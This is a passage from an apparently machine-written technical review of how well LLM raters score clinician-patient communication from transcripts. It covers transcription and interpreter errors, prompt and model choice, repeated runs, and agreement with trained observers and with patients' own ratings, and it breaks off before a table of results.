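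The questionnaires measured symptoms, so the study applies only by analogy to whether patients felt heard. That should be harder to recover from a transcript in one respect, because doctors ask patients about their symptoms but rarely ask "Do you feel that I'm listening?", and few patients volunteer an answer. It may be easier in another respect, because the transcript contains the doctor's words, which are much of what the patient was reacting to. A model can use those words to predict the patient's reaction, but that is different from finding evidence of it. If GPT-5 had been required to score every item, it would have had to guess most of the answers, and the guesses would have looked the same as the scores based on evidence.

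### Errors in the recording chain

Even information the patient said aloud may not reach the LLM rater. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes how a scribe works in stages. A microphone captures the sound, software converts it to text and assigns each stretch of speech to a speaker, and a language model drafts the note. Each stage receives only the previous stage's output, so early mistakes carry over into later stages. They also affect an LLM rater that reads the transcript.

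Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, measured these errors in 12 consultations between medical students and three standardised patients. A ceiling microphone recorded the conversations, and Google's NotebookLM transcribed them in mid-2025. Compared with a physician's manual transcripts, NotebookLM got 3.3% of the words wrong or left them out. The error rate was 7.2% for patients and 1.9% for students. Patients spoke only a quarter of the words, but their speech contained more than half of the errors. Most of the errors in patients' speech were missing words. With only three people playing patients, the difference may partly reflect their particular voices or where they sat.

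Losing the patient's words can raise a communication score. If the software drops the sentence about the sister's cancer, "That must be frightening" reads as a kind response to the scan result, and the transcript no longer shows that the doctor missed a chance to explore the patient's fear. Losing words could also lower the score, for example if the software drops the question that a long explanation answered. Errors in medical terms are more likely to make a clear explanation look confused. They accounted for 15% of the word errors in the study but 42% of the errors that changed the meaning.

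Clearer audio reduces transcription errors. When people re-enacted six of the conversations a few feet from a microphone in a quiet room, errors fell from 3.2% of words to 1.0%. Part of the improvement came from the actors not interrupting each other, as the original speakers had done, but Nolan and Burke attributed more of it to sound quality. Errors also varied with the software used. In a pilot on two conversations, the total word error rate was 4.0% for NotebookLM, 10.4% for AssemblyAI and 18.5% for Otter.ai.

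Overall error rates can also hide poor performance on small sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can mean yes and no. In a 2023 test described in *The impact of using AI-powered voice-to-text technology for clinical documentation*, speech recognition from Google and Amazon had overall word error rates of about 12% and 13%, but misrecognised 94.7% and 98.7% of these sounds where they mattered clinically. Newer systems may do better, but a developer should check. Doctors often say "mm-hm" to encourage a patient to go on, so a doctor may seem less attentive if the transcript leaves it out. If the doctor asks "Does that make sense?" and the software drops an unhappy "mm", the rater may miss the only sign that the patient was confused.

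Wrong speaker labels give credit or blame to the wrong person. If the software assigns "That must be frightening" to the patient, the doctor's only expression of empathy disappears. If it assigns the patient's "So it's probably harmless?" to the doctor, her request for reassurance becomes part of the explanation. NotebookLM made an average of 15 errors per conversation in marking where the speaker changed. It also attributed an average of 48 words per conversation to the wrong person, with a range of 3 to 141, so some clinicians could still get an unfair score even when the average is good. Hallmen and André found that restoring the labels in one set of German consultations raised the correlation with experts' ratings by 0.08 to 0.10.

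### Visits with an interpreter

An interpreted visit contains two versions of much of the conversation, and the patient may understand only one of them. An English transcript could include a sympathetic remark from the doctor that the interpreter shortened or left out. The patient also hears the interpreter's tone, and interpreters in *Quality of Serious Illness Communication with Hospitalized Limited English Proficient Patients* said they found it hard to convey the clinician's tone when they were unprepared for an emotional conversation.

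Interpreters can also lose information when relaying what patients say to clinicians. Ta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians*, analysed 27 consultations in Wisconsin. Patients often described pain through stories, and showed its severity by stretching sounds, raising their voices or repeating words. Interpreters summarised the stories, omitted parts and often failed to convey what the emphasis meant, so clinicians may have missed opportunities to show empathy. Pena-Díaz and García Santiago (2026), in *When Distress Goes Unseen*, describe a similar pattern in 15 consultations at a Madrid hospital. Interpreters generally conveyed the medical facts but weakened or left out some expressions of distress. Neither study establishes how common such losses are in general.

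A rater given only the interpreter's English may conclude that the doctor ignored nothing, because the patient's distress is missing from the text. That may be fair to the doctor, who never heard it either, but it doesn't reliably show whether the patient felt understood.

Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, tested whether two AI scribes carried interpreters' mistakes into their notes. Medical students acted out five scripted visits in Spanish and English containing 20 deliberate interpreting errors. The first scribe carried over 55% of the errors, including 80% of those in interpreting the patient's speech and 30% of those in interpreting the clinician's. The second carried over 60%, including 100% of the errors for the patient's speech and 20% for the clinician's. The sample was small. Because the researchers examined finished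 notes, they could not tell whether the transcription or the drafting was at fault.

The cases in which a scribe avoided the error are just as important for an LLM rater. In one script, the clinician told the patient not to use a steroid cream for more than ten days, and the interpreter left this out. One scribe still recorded the limit, presumably from the clinician's English. That makes the note a more accurate record of the advice, but a rater using the same text would credit the clinician with a warning that the patient never received in her own language. To score interpreted visits, a developer needs a transcript of both languages, with a separate translation of what the interpreter said. The software must also distinguish the patient from the interpreter and any relatives. *Beyond Time Saved* identifies this as a particular difficulty, along with people switching languages mid-sentence.

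### Deciding what to score and when to abstain

A developer can go through a questionnaire before running any model and ask what evidence each item requires. For some of the items introduced earlier, the answers look like this:

| Questionnaire item | What a transcript can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Encouraged me to ask questions" | Invitations to ask, and the replies | Whether the doctor's tone or haste discouraged her |
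| "Let me talk without interruptions" | Unfinished sentences, if the software keeps overlapping speech | Interruptions by gesture or by turning away |
| "Making a plan of action with you" | The plan, and who suggested each part | Doubts she kept to herself |
| "Talked in terms I could understand" | Jargon, explanations and requests to clarify | Confusion she didn't mention |
| "Really listening" | Replies that take up what she said | Whether the doctor looked at her or at the computer |
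| "Making you feel at ease" | Friendly words, and any unease she voiced | Tone, expression and how she felt |
| Spending enough time | The length of this visit | How much time she needed, and her other visits |

An LLM rater could reasonably score the behaviour behind the items on questions, interruptions and planning. It can only predict how the patient would answer the item on feeling at ease, and the developer would need to test that prediction against patients' actual answers.

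The rater also needs a rule for abstaining, because models may seldom abstain without one. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had physicians and nine LLMs mark answers to medical questions, with the option to abstain. Physicians abstained more often on questions they considered harder, but seven of the nine models abstained in at most 0.51% of their judgements. GPT-5 abstained much more often in the symptom study, perhaps partly because its instruction was more concrete. It was told to look for direct evidence in the transcript, while the physicians were told to abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge.

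Missing evidence can justify a low score for a doctor's behaviour, but not for a patient's experience. If a complete transcript contains no invitation to ask questions, that is good evidence that the doctor didn't offer one aloud. But the patient may have felt respected even if the transcript contains no sign of it, so the rater should abstain in that case.

Models can also fail to notice omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave LLM judges pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one worked better, although the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. For a consultation,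 this approach would mean listing every concern the patient raised and checking whether the doctor responded to each.

These findings suggest the following checklist:

1. Check that the item is about the recorded visit. If it covers six months, as the CAHPS items do, one transcript can't answer it.
2. Decide whether the score will describe the clinician's behaviour or predict the patient's experience, and label it accordingly.
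3. Write down what evidence would separate a low score from a high one. If it depends on gaze, touch or tone, use video or audio, or leave the item to the patient.
4. Compare a sample of transcripts with the audio, checking the patient's words, the speaker labels and any interpreted speech separately. Exclude a visit if errors affect the passages that the score depends on.
5. Require the model to quote the passage behind each score, or to list what it looked for and did not find. Use ordinary software to confirm that the quotation is in the transcript.
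6. Make the model leave the item blank if the evidence is missing or could support very different scores. A middle score of 3 would wrongly suggest an average consultation.
7. Report the share of blanks for each item, and don't calculate a total from the few that remain. At the 63% rate in the symptom study, an average ten-item form would have about six missing, and the CARE Measure allows only two.

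## Building the rater and testing it against trained observers

After identifying which items can be rated from a transcript, a developer builds an LLM rater for them and compares its scores with people's. Trained observers are a convenient standard because they can rate old recordings, whereas patients can only answer while they still remember the visit.

The system that Hallmen and André built for training courses at a German university shows how each step works. They had recordings of 195 role-plays. In 57, medical students advised a standardised patient worried about a tick bite. In 53, medical students talked to an actor playing a parent hesitant about vaccinating a baby. In the other 85, trainee teachers talked to an actor or fellow student playing a pupil's parent. The system had to predict an expert's overall rating of each session, from 1 to 5.

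It does this in two stages. LLMs small enough to run on the university's own computers first read the transcript and score several constructs, such as empathy and structure, without seeing any expert's rating. A statistical model then combines these scores into a prediction. Hallmen and André trained the statistical model on two of the three sets of role-plays and tested it on the third, then repeated this so that each set was used once for testing. Their main results are Spearman correlations (ρ) between the predictions and the experts' ratings, averaged over the three tests.

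### Choosing the constructs and writing the prompt

Hallmen and André first asked Google's Gemma 3 to rate five general qualities: empathy, structure, clarity, responsiveness and engagement. The resulting ρ was 0.321. They then asked it to rate eight constructs, most of which came from instruments the medical experts had used. The constructs included active listening, coherence and mirroring (restating what the other person said or naming the emotion behind it).

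| What the prompt asked for | ρ with experts |
|---|---|
| Five general qualities | 0.321 |
| Eight expert constructs, each with a one-line explanation | 0.414 |
| The same eight, with descriptions of the score levels | 0.418 |

Part of the first gain may come from combining eight scores instead of five, and from one of the eight being an overall grade. The level descriptions defined what each score meant. For active listening, 1 was none, 3 was several instances with little variety, and 5 was varied and appropriate use throughout. Including these descriptions nearly tripled the length of the prompt but added only 0.004, less than the difference between two runs of the same prompt.

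Detailed descriptions helped more in *Automating the Observer OPTION-5 measure of shared decision making*, by Selvaraj, Yen and colleagues, which tested several GPT-4o prompts on 40 breast cancer consultations. Observers use OPTION-5 to score how far a clinician involves the patient in a decision, rating five items from 0 to 4. When the prompt covered one item at a time and gave only its definition, the correlation with human ratings was 0.22. Detailed descriptions and examples raised it to 0.45. When the prompt covered all five items at once, the correlation was 0.46 with definitions alone and 0.50 with the descriptions.

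This is probably because the items are easy to confuse. A model prompted with one item often counted passages that belonged to another, and including all five in the prompt reduced these mistakes. Descriptions may therefore matter most when the prompt doesn't otherwise make clear how the items differ. The evidence is weak, though, because a correlation of 0.50 in 40 consultations has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.70.

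Some constructs are harder to score than others, however good the prompt. In *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026), two LLMs and a physician checked 12 student consultations about chest pain against a list. Kappa between each LLM and the physician was 0.89 for 55 items about whether the student had obtained a particular fact, but only 0.62 for ChatGPT and 0.64 for Gemini for 19 items about explaining the diagnosis, the plan and the advice. Both kinds of item were marked only as present or absent, but deciding whether a student has explained a plan takes more judgement than deciding whether they asked about smoking.

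Ratings of empathy show the same pattern. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, studied 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three LLMs rated the supporter on 21 items from four published or newly developed frameworks. Weighted kappa between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts was 0.86 for whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, usually by asking a question, but only 0.17 for whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions. The experts agreed with one another more about dismissal, with kappas between 0.35 and 0.51, so the item is hard to rate but some agreement is possible.

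If people can't agree on an item at all, there is no standard to test a model against. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), pairs of people rated 12 simulated consultations for naturalness, fluency and coherence, and their ICCs were 0.13, −0.13 and −0.04. A developer who finds agreement this low should rewrite or drop the item before trying another model.

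### Choosing a model and keeping a fair test

An LLM that gives nearly every consultation a 4 doesn't distinguish good consultations from poor ones, even if each score looks plausible. Hallmen and André therefore screened models on 30 sessions before using them on all 195. A model had to return scores in a usable format for at least 90% of the sessions within three attempts. The standard deviation of its scores between sessions also had to average at least 0.35 across the constructs. A model that gave 27 sessions a 4 and three sessions a 5 on every construct would have a standard deviation of about 0.30 and would fail.

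Gemma 4 12B and the smaller version of IBM's Granite 4.1 failed because their scores bunched at the top of the scale, the same ceiling effect that affects patient surveys. Qwen 3.6 failed in reasoning mode, in which a model generates intermediate working before it answers, because it returned usable scores for only 63% of sessions. This screening requires no human ratings, but it can't show that the variation in scores means anything, since a program that gave random scores would pass.

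Newer models and longer reasoning do not reliably improve the scores. Hasan and colleagues compared ten set-ups for the SOPHIE platform, and GPT-4.1 had the highest overall correlation with human raters, 0.774. They chose the newer GPT-5.4, which had a correlation of 0.759, for its combination of agreement and low error. More reasoning lowered the correlation for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 but raised it for their smaller "mini" versions. Size made a larger difference in the breast cancer consultations, where GPT-4o reached 0.64 in the final test and GPT-4o mini reached 0.20.

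A developer who tries many models and prompts on the same few consultations will find one that does well partly by luck. This happened when Hallmen and André instructed Gemma 3 to use the full scale and to differentiate between constructs. On 30 sessions, the correlation between its scores and the experts' ratings rose from 0.35 to 0.53 for coherence and from 0.30 to 0.48 for mirroring. When they repeated the comparison on all 195 sessions, the correlation rose only from 0.35 to 0.39 for coherence and fell from 0.33 to 0.29 for mirroring.

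The remedy is to choose the prompt and model on one set of consultations and report results from another. Selvaraj and colleagues developed their prompt on 40 consultations and tested it on 247 others. Hasan and colleagues, however, used the same archived recordings to choose GPT-5.4 and to measure its agreement. This probably didn't inflate their correlation much, since three of the other set-ups had higher ones, but their platform still needs a test on new recordings.

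### Repeating the run

LLM output is partly random, so the same transcript and prompt can produce a different score each time. Dhillon, Lee and Hu measured this variation in *Evaluating the Pediatric Behavior Guidance of Students Based on Actual Clinical Transcripts*, using transcripts of 40 real appointments in which dental students treated children aged 4 to 12. They had two versions of ChatGPT score each transcript three times on a 15-point scale of how well the student guided the child's behaviour.

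| | GPT-4o | o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three runs | 7 of 40 (18%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Average gap between highest and lowest score | 1.7 points | 2.9 points |
| Largest gap | 4 points | 7 points |

With gaps this large, a student could pass on one run and fail on the next. The paid model, o4-mini-high, was the less consistent of the two in this study.

When Hallmen and André reran one of their raters on 30 sessions, it reproduced 91% to 95% of its scores exactly. This looks much better than the dental result partly because the dental figure was for totals, which change whenever any item changes and so repeat less often than single scores. Nearly all the German scores were also within a point of the most common score, which makes repetition easier. The correlations between runs, which depend on how the sessions rank, were lower, at 0.75 to 0.83 for constructs whose scores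 varied.

Averaging several runs removes much of the random variation in a model's ratings. In *AI- vs Human-Based Assessment of Medical Interview Transcripts* (2026), OpenAI's o1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro each scored seven interviews five times. The ICC rose from 0.77 for a single run to 0.94 for the five-run average with o1 Pro, and from 0.82 to 0.96 with GPT-5 Pro. The researchers contrast these values with an ICC of 0.38 among five physicians and conclude that the AI ratings were more reliable.

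That comparison is unfair to the physicians because it sets a model's agreement with itself against the agreement among five different people. One person who rates the same transcript twice can also be very consistent. In the dental study, the human rater rescored eight transcripts and reached a kappa of 0.94 with the first scores. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that recur on every run, such as always mistaking a brisk explanation for a cold one.

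Submitting several transcripts together can also affect the scores. GPT-5 Pro received the seven interviews in batches of four and three, so its score for one participant may have depended on the others in the batch. Submitting each transcript in its own conversation avoids this problem.

### Combining raters and improving the input

Different models make partly different mistakes, so combining them can work better than running one model repeatedly. Hallmen and André combined four raters. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 each scored the general qualities, while Gemma 3 and the larger Granite 4.1 each scored the expert constructs. The best single rater reached a ρ of 0.448, and the four combined reached 0.523.

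A simple formula shows why the mixture matters. Suppose that each of k raters has a correlation of v with the experts and of c with each of the other raters, and that all their scores are equally spread out. The correlation between their average and the experts is then

v × √k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1) × c)

The four German raters had an average correlation with the experts (v) of about 0.38. If their average correlation with each other (c) were 0.4, their averaged rating would correlate 0.51 with the experts. If c were 0.9, as it might be for four near-copies of one model, that correlation would be only 0.40, because a fourth rater adds little when its ratings nearly always match the other three.

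The real system used a statistical model instead of a plain average, so its result of 0.523 also depended on training that model with 110 to 142 expert-rated sessions from the other sets of role-plays. Without that training, the overall grade from one Gemma rater had correlations of 0.32, 0.29 and 0.41 with the experts in the three sets. A medical school that has no expert ratings should expect results weaker than 0.523.

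A course may be able to borrow ratings from elsewhere, though. For the four language raters, training on the other two sets gave 0.523, compared with 0.466 for training within the set being tested. The average difference shrank to 0.006 when Hallmen and André tested both versions on identical small groups of sessions. So the borrowed ratings worked about as well as a course's own, at least between courses at one university.

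Adding video and audio measurements raised ρ from 0.523 to 0.533, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.019 to 0.040, so the addition may not have helped. The experts' instruments mostly concern what the student says, which favours the transcript.

Correcting the speaker labels helped more. In the vaccination role-plays, a microphone failure had left both speakers on one audio channel, and the software attributed 16.1% of the speech segments to the wrong person. After Hallmen and André corrected the labels using human annotations, ρ for that set rose from 0.402 to 0.486 for the four language raters. The labels matter less when the two speakers use very different language. With all labels removed, the average correlation for individual constructs rose slightly in the medical role-plays, perhaps because a doctor's language is easy to recognise, but fell by 0.19 in the parent-teacher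 conversations.

### Rankings and levels

A ρ of about 0.5 means that the German system can put sessions in a rough order. Its predicted ratings are a poor guide to what the expert would actually have said, as the averages show:

| Expert's rating | Sessions | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very poor) | 2 | 3.52 |
| 2 | 32 | 3.28 |
| 3 | 41 | 3.59 |
| 4 | 73 | 3.75 |
| 5 (very good) | 47 | 3.94 |

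The average prediction rises with each step in the expert rating from 2 upwards, but only from 3.28 to 3.94. A student the expert rated 2 would typically receive a prediction above the middle of the scale. Weighted kappa was only 0.33. The average error was 0.70 points, compared with 0.82 for a program that gave every session the experts' average rating. Hallmen and André recommend using the system to decide which sessions to look at first. That use is unproven for the worst sessions, because the experts gave only two sessions a 1, and the system placed both near the middle of the scale.

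Some of this compression is a sensible response to weak evidence. A statistical model that aims for small errors will keep its predictions close to the average unless it has good reason to move away. A developer could stretch the predictions until they covered the whole scale as the experts' ratings do, but that would stretch the errors too. If the stretched predictions have the same mean and variance as the experts' ratings, their mean squared error is

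2 × (1 − r) × variance of the experts' ratings

Giving everybody the average rating produces a mean squared error equal to the variance. The formula gives the same error when the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, the stretched scores would look like expert ratings but would be no more accurate, by this measure, than ignoring the transcripts.

Calibration, or adjusting scores to match a human standard, works better when an LLM rater is consistently too generous or too harsh. GPT-4o gave the dental students an average of 10.1 out of 15, compared with 8.9 from the human rater. In the breast cancer study, which used a scale from 0 to 4, it scored each item about 0.25 points higher than the human raters, and the gap grew at higher scores. A developer can estimate such a gap on one set of human-rated consultations, subtract it from the LLM's scores, and check the result on another set.

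Developers seldom take these steps. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies in which LLMs judged healthcare material. Nearly all relied on prompt design, but only 18 combined several judgements and eight used calibration, which the review defined broadly to include checks for bias towards longer answers.

Ratings of consultations should also be checked for the effect of length. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, an LLM rater scored an AI clinician in 60 scenarios, once with a person playing the patient and once with a simulated patient. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.43, which suggests that they reflected something stable about how the clinician handled each scenario. The correlation fell to 0.27 after the researchers controlled for the number of messages the clinician sent to the human patient, so conversation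 length may explain part of the apparent consistency in quality. The adjustment made little difference for the untrained version of the same clinician.

### How closely LLM raters match trained observers

Early results looked excellent because the test was easy. *PALLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT models on eight palliative care conversations that clinicians had scripted, half to show good communication and half to show bad. The models identified the intended behaviours with over 90% balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to passages with and without the behaviour. They only had to decide whether each passage in a good script showed a good behaviour or nothing notable, and whether each passage in a bad script showed a bad one. The test did not include the mix of good and bad communication found in an ordinary doctor's conversations.

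The SOPHIE study is a harder test, using recordings of clinicians talking to standardised patients. Hasan and colleagues compared each rater with the average of the others. Of the six sources of ratings, GPT-5.4 had the third-highest correlation and the lowest average error. Its ICC was 0.746, with a confidence interval of 0.640 to 0.830 that overlapped with those of all the human raters.

The comparison slightly favours the model. Hasan and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with the average of five human sources, but each human source with the average of only four. An average of five is usually steadier and therefore easier to match. All the recordings came from one scenario about an older woman with advanced cancer, while the platform now offers 24 scenarios, including ones in dentistry and newborn care.

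Agreement also varied widely between skills, which the overall figure doesn't show. GPT-5.4's correlation with the human average was 0.799 for empowering the patient and 0.670 for empathising, but only 0.426 for being explicit. None of the ten set-ups did better than 0.598 on that skill, and the researchers don't know why. A learner would have much less reason to trust a low score for being explicit than a low overall score.

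The Observer OPTION-5 study is the largest of these tests to use real consultations. It covered 287 conversations between women with early breast cancer and 12 surgeons at four cancer centres. Two trained observers listened to each recording and scored it. In the 247 consultations kept for testing, GPT-4o's total scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the average of the observers' totals, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's had a correlation of 0.59. The correlation between the two observers was 0.77.

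Selvaraj and colleagues treat 0.77 as the highest correlation a model could reach, which would put GPT-4o at 83% of the maximum. That is too flattering. The model's score was compared with an average of two observers, which is more reliable than either observer alone. On the usual assumption that their errors are independent, the reliability of the average is

2 × 0.77 ÷ (1 + 0.77) = 0.87

and a perfect rater could expect a correlation of about 0.93 with it (the square root of 0.87). A fairer comparison is between the model's expected correlation with one observer, about 0.60, and the 0.77 that the observers had with each other. So GPT-4o still did reasonably well, but a second trained observer would have been clearly better.

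Its performance also varied widely between the items:

| What the surgeon does | The two observers | GPT-4o and observers | Gemini 1.5 Pro and observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes clear that there is a choice | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Offers support in thinking it over | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Explains and compares the options | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Asks for the patient's preferences | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
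| Uses the preferences in the decision | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Disagreement between the observers may help explain the poor results for the first two items, but not for the third, on which the observers agreed most. The way the researchers combined scores could be partly responsible. They fed each transcript to the model in stretches of 120 lines and averaged the scores that were above zero. A surgeon who compared the options very well in one stretch and not at all in three others would get 4, the same as one who compared them very well throughout. An observer who had heard the whole conversation might give the first surgeon a lower score.

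The models agreed more closely with the observers when scores were averaged over each surgeon's many consultations, because chance errors in single consultations partly cancel out. The correlation between the models' and the observers' average scores was 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But with only 12 surgeons, the confidence interval for 0.75 runs from roughly 0.31 to 0.93. The surgeons had also taken part in a trial of tools for shared decisions, which probably made their conversations more varied than usual and the better ones easier to recognise.

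In the text conversations about personal problems, the median weighted kappa between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts was 0.60, slightly above the 0.58 between pairs of experts. The crowdworkers reached 0.33. Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than a single expert's ratings. Their more useful finding is that the model tended to agree more with the experts on items where the experts agreed more with one another, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 21 items. A developer can therefore identify items that are likely to be weak by having a few experts rate a sample before testing any model.

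Other studies have found similar numbers. Li and colleagues reviewed 134 studies and compared correlations between LLM and expert scores in 13 of them. The median was 0.69 and the range was 0.40 to 0.94. The low correlations came mainly from open-ended counselling and from clinical texts scored on several dimensions. Most of the 134 studies tested LLMs as judges of AI-generated material, such as clinical notes and answers to medical questions, so the median is only a rough guide to how well LLMs judge a doctor's conversation.

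The review also warns about how researchers count agreement. When several experts disagree, almost any answer will match at least one of them. In one study, an LLM judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time.

### What these tests leave open about patients

None of these studies tested an LLM rater against the judgement of patients under treatment. The breast cancer study comes closest because it involved real patients, but it compared the rater with observers' judgement of the surgeon.

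In Hallmen and André's study, the standardised patients in the medical role-plays also scored the students, using the same instrument as the experts. Their ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.33 in the tick-bite consultations and 0.47 in the vaccination ones. The students' ratings of themselves correlated with the experts' at 0.31 and 0.29. The full system's predictions correlated more strongly with the experts' ratings than either group's ratings did, at 0.485 and 0.517.

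That is a success if the aim is to reproduce the experts' judgement, but it is not evidence that the system can rate how the conversation felt to the person being advised. If the system picked up nothing that the experts missed, its correlation with the standardised patients, by the formula used earlier for patients and observers, would be only 0.16 in the tick-bite consultations and 0.24 in the vaccination ones. Without that assumption, the formula allows anything from −0.67 to 0.99 for the tick-bite consultations, so we can infer almost nothing from the test against experts about agreement with standardised patients, let alone real ones.

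Changing the question in the prompt doesn't solve this. One of the eight constructs in the German study was the other person's probable satisfaction at the end of the conversation. The estimate helped predict the expert's overall rating, but nobody checked it against the other person's actual satisfaction.

A rater that agrees more closely with experts could agree less with the people being helped. For six items in the text conversations, including feeling understood and feeling validated, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who had asked for support. These ratings agreed better with the crowdworkers' (median weighted kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11), even though the crowdworkers' ratings looked poor by the experts' standard.

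Kumar and colleagues suggest this may be because both groups were generous raters, perhaps out of politeness. Shared generosity would raise weighted kappa even if the crowdworkers were no better than the experts at telling which replies had made someone feel understood. A correlation would help distinguish shared generosity from better judgment.

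## How well automated scores have matched patients' own ratings

Few studies have compared automated scores with ratings from the patients in the conversations, and almost none of these studies covered ordinary medical visits. Most were in psychotherapy, counselling and psychiatry, where correlations have ranged from about 0.15 for early systems to about 0.5 for a recent one.

### Early predictions from therapy sessions

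Psychotherapy researchers often ask patients to rate the therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between patient and therapist. The questionnaires usually cover agreement on the goals of treatment, agreement on the tasks meant to achieve them, and the personal bond. The alliance is broader than patients' view of how well a clinician communicates, but the two overlap.

In *Machine Learning and Natural Language Processing in Psychotherapy Research*, Goldberg, Flemotomos and colleagues (2020) used recordings of 1,235 sessions between 386 clients and 40 therapists at an American university counselling centre. Clients rated four statements, including one that the therapist "really understands me". Software transcribed the sessions and counted the words and two-word phrases in each, giving rarer ones more weight. A regression model then learned which words and phrases went with high and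 low ratings. The researchers tested the model on therapists whose sessions were not in the training data.

Clients' ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.15 with predictions from the therapist's words and 0.11 with predictions from the client's words. The better model's mean squared error was 0.67, compared with 0.69 for giving every session the average rating. The words most closely linked to high ratings included "group", "husband" and "phone", and those linked to low ratings included "counseling", "Monday" and "physical". These words, which Goldberg and colleagues listed only as illustrations, don't look like signs of a good or bad relationship.

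Transcription errors and the timing of the ratings may have weakened the result. The speech-recognition software had a word error rate of 36%. Clients rated each session just before the next one, so they had to remember how they had felt. Those who never came back didn't rate their final session, so some of the worst sessions are probably missing.

*Measuring Alliance and Symptom Severity in Psychotherapy Transcripts Using Bert Topic Modeling* (Lalk, Steinbrenner and colleagues, 2024) avoided both problems by using transcripts that psychology students made by hand and alliance ratings that patients gave after each session. It covered 552 sessions with 124 patients at a clinic in Trier, Germany. Software sorted what each speaker said into 250 topics, such as work, medication or holidays, and a model predicted the rating from how often each topic came up. For patients outside the training data,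 the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.16 using the therapist's topics and 0.05 using the patient's. Cleaner transcripts and prompter ratings therefore didn't clearly improve the match, although the patients and the method also differed.

The German study also shows why models should be tested on new patients. When sessions from the same patient could appear in both the training and test data, a model based on words and short phrases reached 0.48. But a model given only the patient's identity reached 0.64, and no language-based model did better. Much of the word-based model's score may have come from identifying patients by the subjects they kept returning to.

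Smaller studies have looked for individual markers of a good alliance. *A natural language processing approach reveals first-person pronoun usage and non-fluency* (Ryu, Heisig and colleagues, 2023) identified first-person pronouns and hesitant speech as markers in 28 psychotherapy transcripts. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so these markers need checking in larger samples.

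### Psychiatric patients and their interviewers

Shi and colleagues had interviewers guess how patients had experienced a conversation, and tested whether software could guess better. The patients were 38 inpatients with a major depressive episode, who each had one to four video conversations with a research assistant. The conversations lasted 47 minutes on average and could be about anything, with no set clinical task such as explaining a scan result. Afterwards, patients rated from 0 to 100 whether they felt better, whether the discussion had helped, and how easy it had been to share personal information. The reference rating was the average of these three answers.

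This system was not an LLM rater of the kind described so far, because nobody prompted a model to give a score. A language model converted each 30-second stretch of transcript into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Statistical models then learned to predict the patients' ratings from the embeddings. The researchers tried five types of model, always testing on patients who were not in the training data, and repeated the whole procedure 40 times with different divisions of the patients. The main results for the 106 interviews were:

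| Source of the estimate | Correlation with patients | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The average rating for everyone | – | 16.1 |
| Interviewer | 0.365 | 15.7 |
| Ridge regression, a simple statistical model | 0.286 | 16.7 |
| BiLSTM, a neural network that uses the order of the passages | 0.270 | 15.3 |
| Ridge regression averaged with the interviewer | 0.390 | 14.7 |
| BiLSTM averaged with the interviewer | 0.403 | 14.2 |

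Of the five automatic models, ridge regression had the highest correlation with patients' ratings, but its average error was larger than if everyone had been given the same rating. The interviewers ranked the conversations better than any of the models. Averaging the interviewer's guess with a model's prediction gave a higher correlation than either alone, and this was true for every model. The transcripts therefore seem to contain some information about the patients' experience that the interviewers missed.

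The gain from 0.365 to 0.403 is small for a study of this size. With 106 interviews, the 95% confidence interval for the interviewers' correlation of 0.365 runs from roughly 0.19 to 0.52, and it would be wider after allowing for patients who were interviewed more than once. The reported p-value for the gain is tiny, but it comes from comparing the 40 repetitions, which all used the same interviews. It therefore shows that the gain didn't depend on how the researchers divided the patients, but not that the gain would recur with new patients.

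The interviewer's words predicted the patient's rating better than the patient's own words did. With ridge regression, the correlation was 0.298 for the interviewer's words and 0.192 for the patient's. With the neural network, the correlations were 0.285 and 0.079, respectively. Both earlier therapy studies found the same pattern. Shi and colleagues suggest that patients' language depends heavily on their symptoms and the topics they choose, while the interviewer's language shows how the interviewer responded and whether they let the patient speak. They caution against interpreting this as cause and effect. Even so, a developer who tells an LLM rater to look only for the patient's reactions may be excluding the more useful part of the transcript.

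### Prompted LLMs and counselling clients

The closest test of LLM raters so far is *CARE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the CARE Measure. It used 793 text-based sessions between professional counsellors and 82 clients of a Chinese online service. After each 50-minute session, the client answered 12 questions about the alliance on a scale from 1 to 5, four each on goals, tasks and the bond.

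The researchers gave 11 LLMs the conversation and a question from the form. The prompt told the model to answer as if it were the client and to support its answer with quotations. They also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the clients' ratings, and tested it on clients who were not in the training data. The table shows some of the correlations with the clients' ratings:

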